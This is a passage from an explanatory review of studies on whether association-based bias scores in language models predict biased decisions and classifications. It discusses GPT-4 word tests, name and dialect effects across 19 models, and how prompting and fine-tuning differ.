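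To see whether the associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word test and then make a related choice. For example, it might write short profiles of Julia and Ben and suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each additional point of association bias multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by e^0.986, or 2.68. If GPT-4 made such a decision half of the time after a balanced word assignment, it would do so 73% of the time after a completely stereotypical one (2.68 / 3.68).

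Embeddings predicted the decisions less well than the word tests did. This may be because the team had no access to GPT-4's embeddings and used two separate OpenAI embedding models instead. However, they found the same ranking in Llama 3 8B, where they needed no substitute. The embedding scores and the word tests correlated moderately for individual prompts (0.36) and more strongly for whole stereotypes (0.72).

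Two features of the design favour the word test as a predictor of the decision. GPT-4 completed both tasks in one prompt, so its word assignments were still in its context when it made the decision, and it may have kept the second answer consistent with the first. The decision also resembles the word test, since in both the model distributes two items between two groups. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this similarity and take it as a sign that association tests predict a decision better the more closely they resemble it.

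A strong association in a forced choice between two groups may have little effect on a toxicity classifier, because the classifier judges one comment at a time. Much of GPT-4's bias disappeared when it had to answer yes or no about a single person. It endorsed science for female students 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested another possible warning sign, bias in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and found it unreliable. Across five models and 11 kinds of bias in BBQ, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Another language model labelled which reasoning was biased, and its mistakes would lower the correlation. Reasoning does influence the answer, since adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt made all five models less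 biased.

### Names and dialect in 19 models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the largest test of classification by prompt. In it, 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, made more than four million yes-or-no judgments about short texts between January and March 2026.

For the main experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 self-introductions with sentences such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home" and changed only the first name. The models judged each person on 39 questions. The shifts were consistent in direction but small. Of 19 models, 18 were more likely to call people with Black names aggressive, by 1.2 percentage points on average. The largest average penalty was 6 points, which people with Black names received on self-discipline. Only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant.

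Some results contradict the stereotypes. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and 18 rated them as less angry. Arab names had practically no effect on the models' ratings of whether someone had been in prison. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models specifically against name discrimination in hiring, because it is easy to check for, and have overcorrected.

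The agreement of 18 or 19 models is weaker evidence than agreement across independent tests, because all the models judged the same texts with the same 40 names per group. A few unrepresentative names could shift all their results at once. Törnberg selected the names with the help of an embedding model, and the Arab list includes "Arlene" and "Rajesh".

Dialect had much larger effects. The second experiment gave the models the same 35 texts in standard American English and in African American English. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

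| Judgment | Change | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 points | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 points | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 points | 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 points | 16 |
| Angry | +15.3 points | 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 points | 18 |

The drop in professional tone may partly reflect register, since many readers would call standard English more formal. The other judgments are harder to explain this way. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme case, classified the writer as having been in prison for 22% of the texts in African American English and none of those in standard English.

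The toxicity result is the closest to a false positive rate, but it isn't quite one, because the 20 texts for this question express frustration or confrontation and nobody established which were toxic. If none were, the false positive rate would be 9 points higher for the dialect.

Törnberg measured the models' behavior but not their associations, so the study shows the harm that an association score is supposed to predict, but not whether any score predicts it. The results fit those of Hofmann and colleagues, whose models associated the dialect with far more negative adjectives than they did explicit mentions of Black people. A researcher could test the link by computing adjective scores for Törnberg's models and checking whether those with the most negative associations also label the most texts as toxic. Only five of the 19 models have published weights, so most would need a prompt-based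 test like that of Bai and colleagues.

### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

The high correlations in prompted models are consistent with the low ones in fine-tuned encoders, because a prompted model uses the same weights to produce the association score and the answer, while fine-tuning changes the weights in between. When Steed and colleagues measured negative sentiment again after fine-tuning RoBERTa, the new scores were unrelated to the old ones.

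Changing the weights does not always have this effect. Nearly all the prompted models had gone through instruction tuning, further training to follow requests. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B with their versions from before this step, and the gender bias of occupations correlated at 0.98 or more between versions. The content of the training probably matters more than whether it took place. Instruction tuning covers many kinds of requests, while a toxicity classifier is trained on tens of thousands of comments to make a single distinction.

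The task may affect the correlation with downstream bias as much as the prompt does. Katô and Miyao, who did not use prompting, found correlations of up to 0.91 on WinoBias but near zero for hate speech. None of the prompting studies compared an association score with false toxicity flags.

The studies also differ in their units of comparison. Most of the low correlations for encoders come from comparing whole models, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within a model. Steed and colleagues compared identity terms within RoBERTa and found a correlation of 0.59, already much closer to the results for prompting.

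An experiment on a single open model could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would compute the model's negative sentiment scores for 50 identity terms, prompt it to classify harmless comments, and record the false positive rate for each term. The researcher would then fine-tune the same model on labelled comments and repeat the measurements. If the link is stronger without fine-tuning, the sentiment scores should predict the prompted model's errors better than the fine-tuned model's.

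Even if the association score strongly predicted downstream bias, it would be less useful to a developer here than with an encoder, where the score can be computed before the classifier exists. A prompted classifier exists as soon as the developer has written the instruction, and running it on a few thousand template sentences takes little more effort than computing the score. The score would be useful mainly for groups that such templates miss because the text never names them, such as speakers of a dialect.
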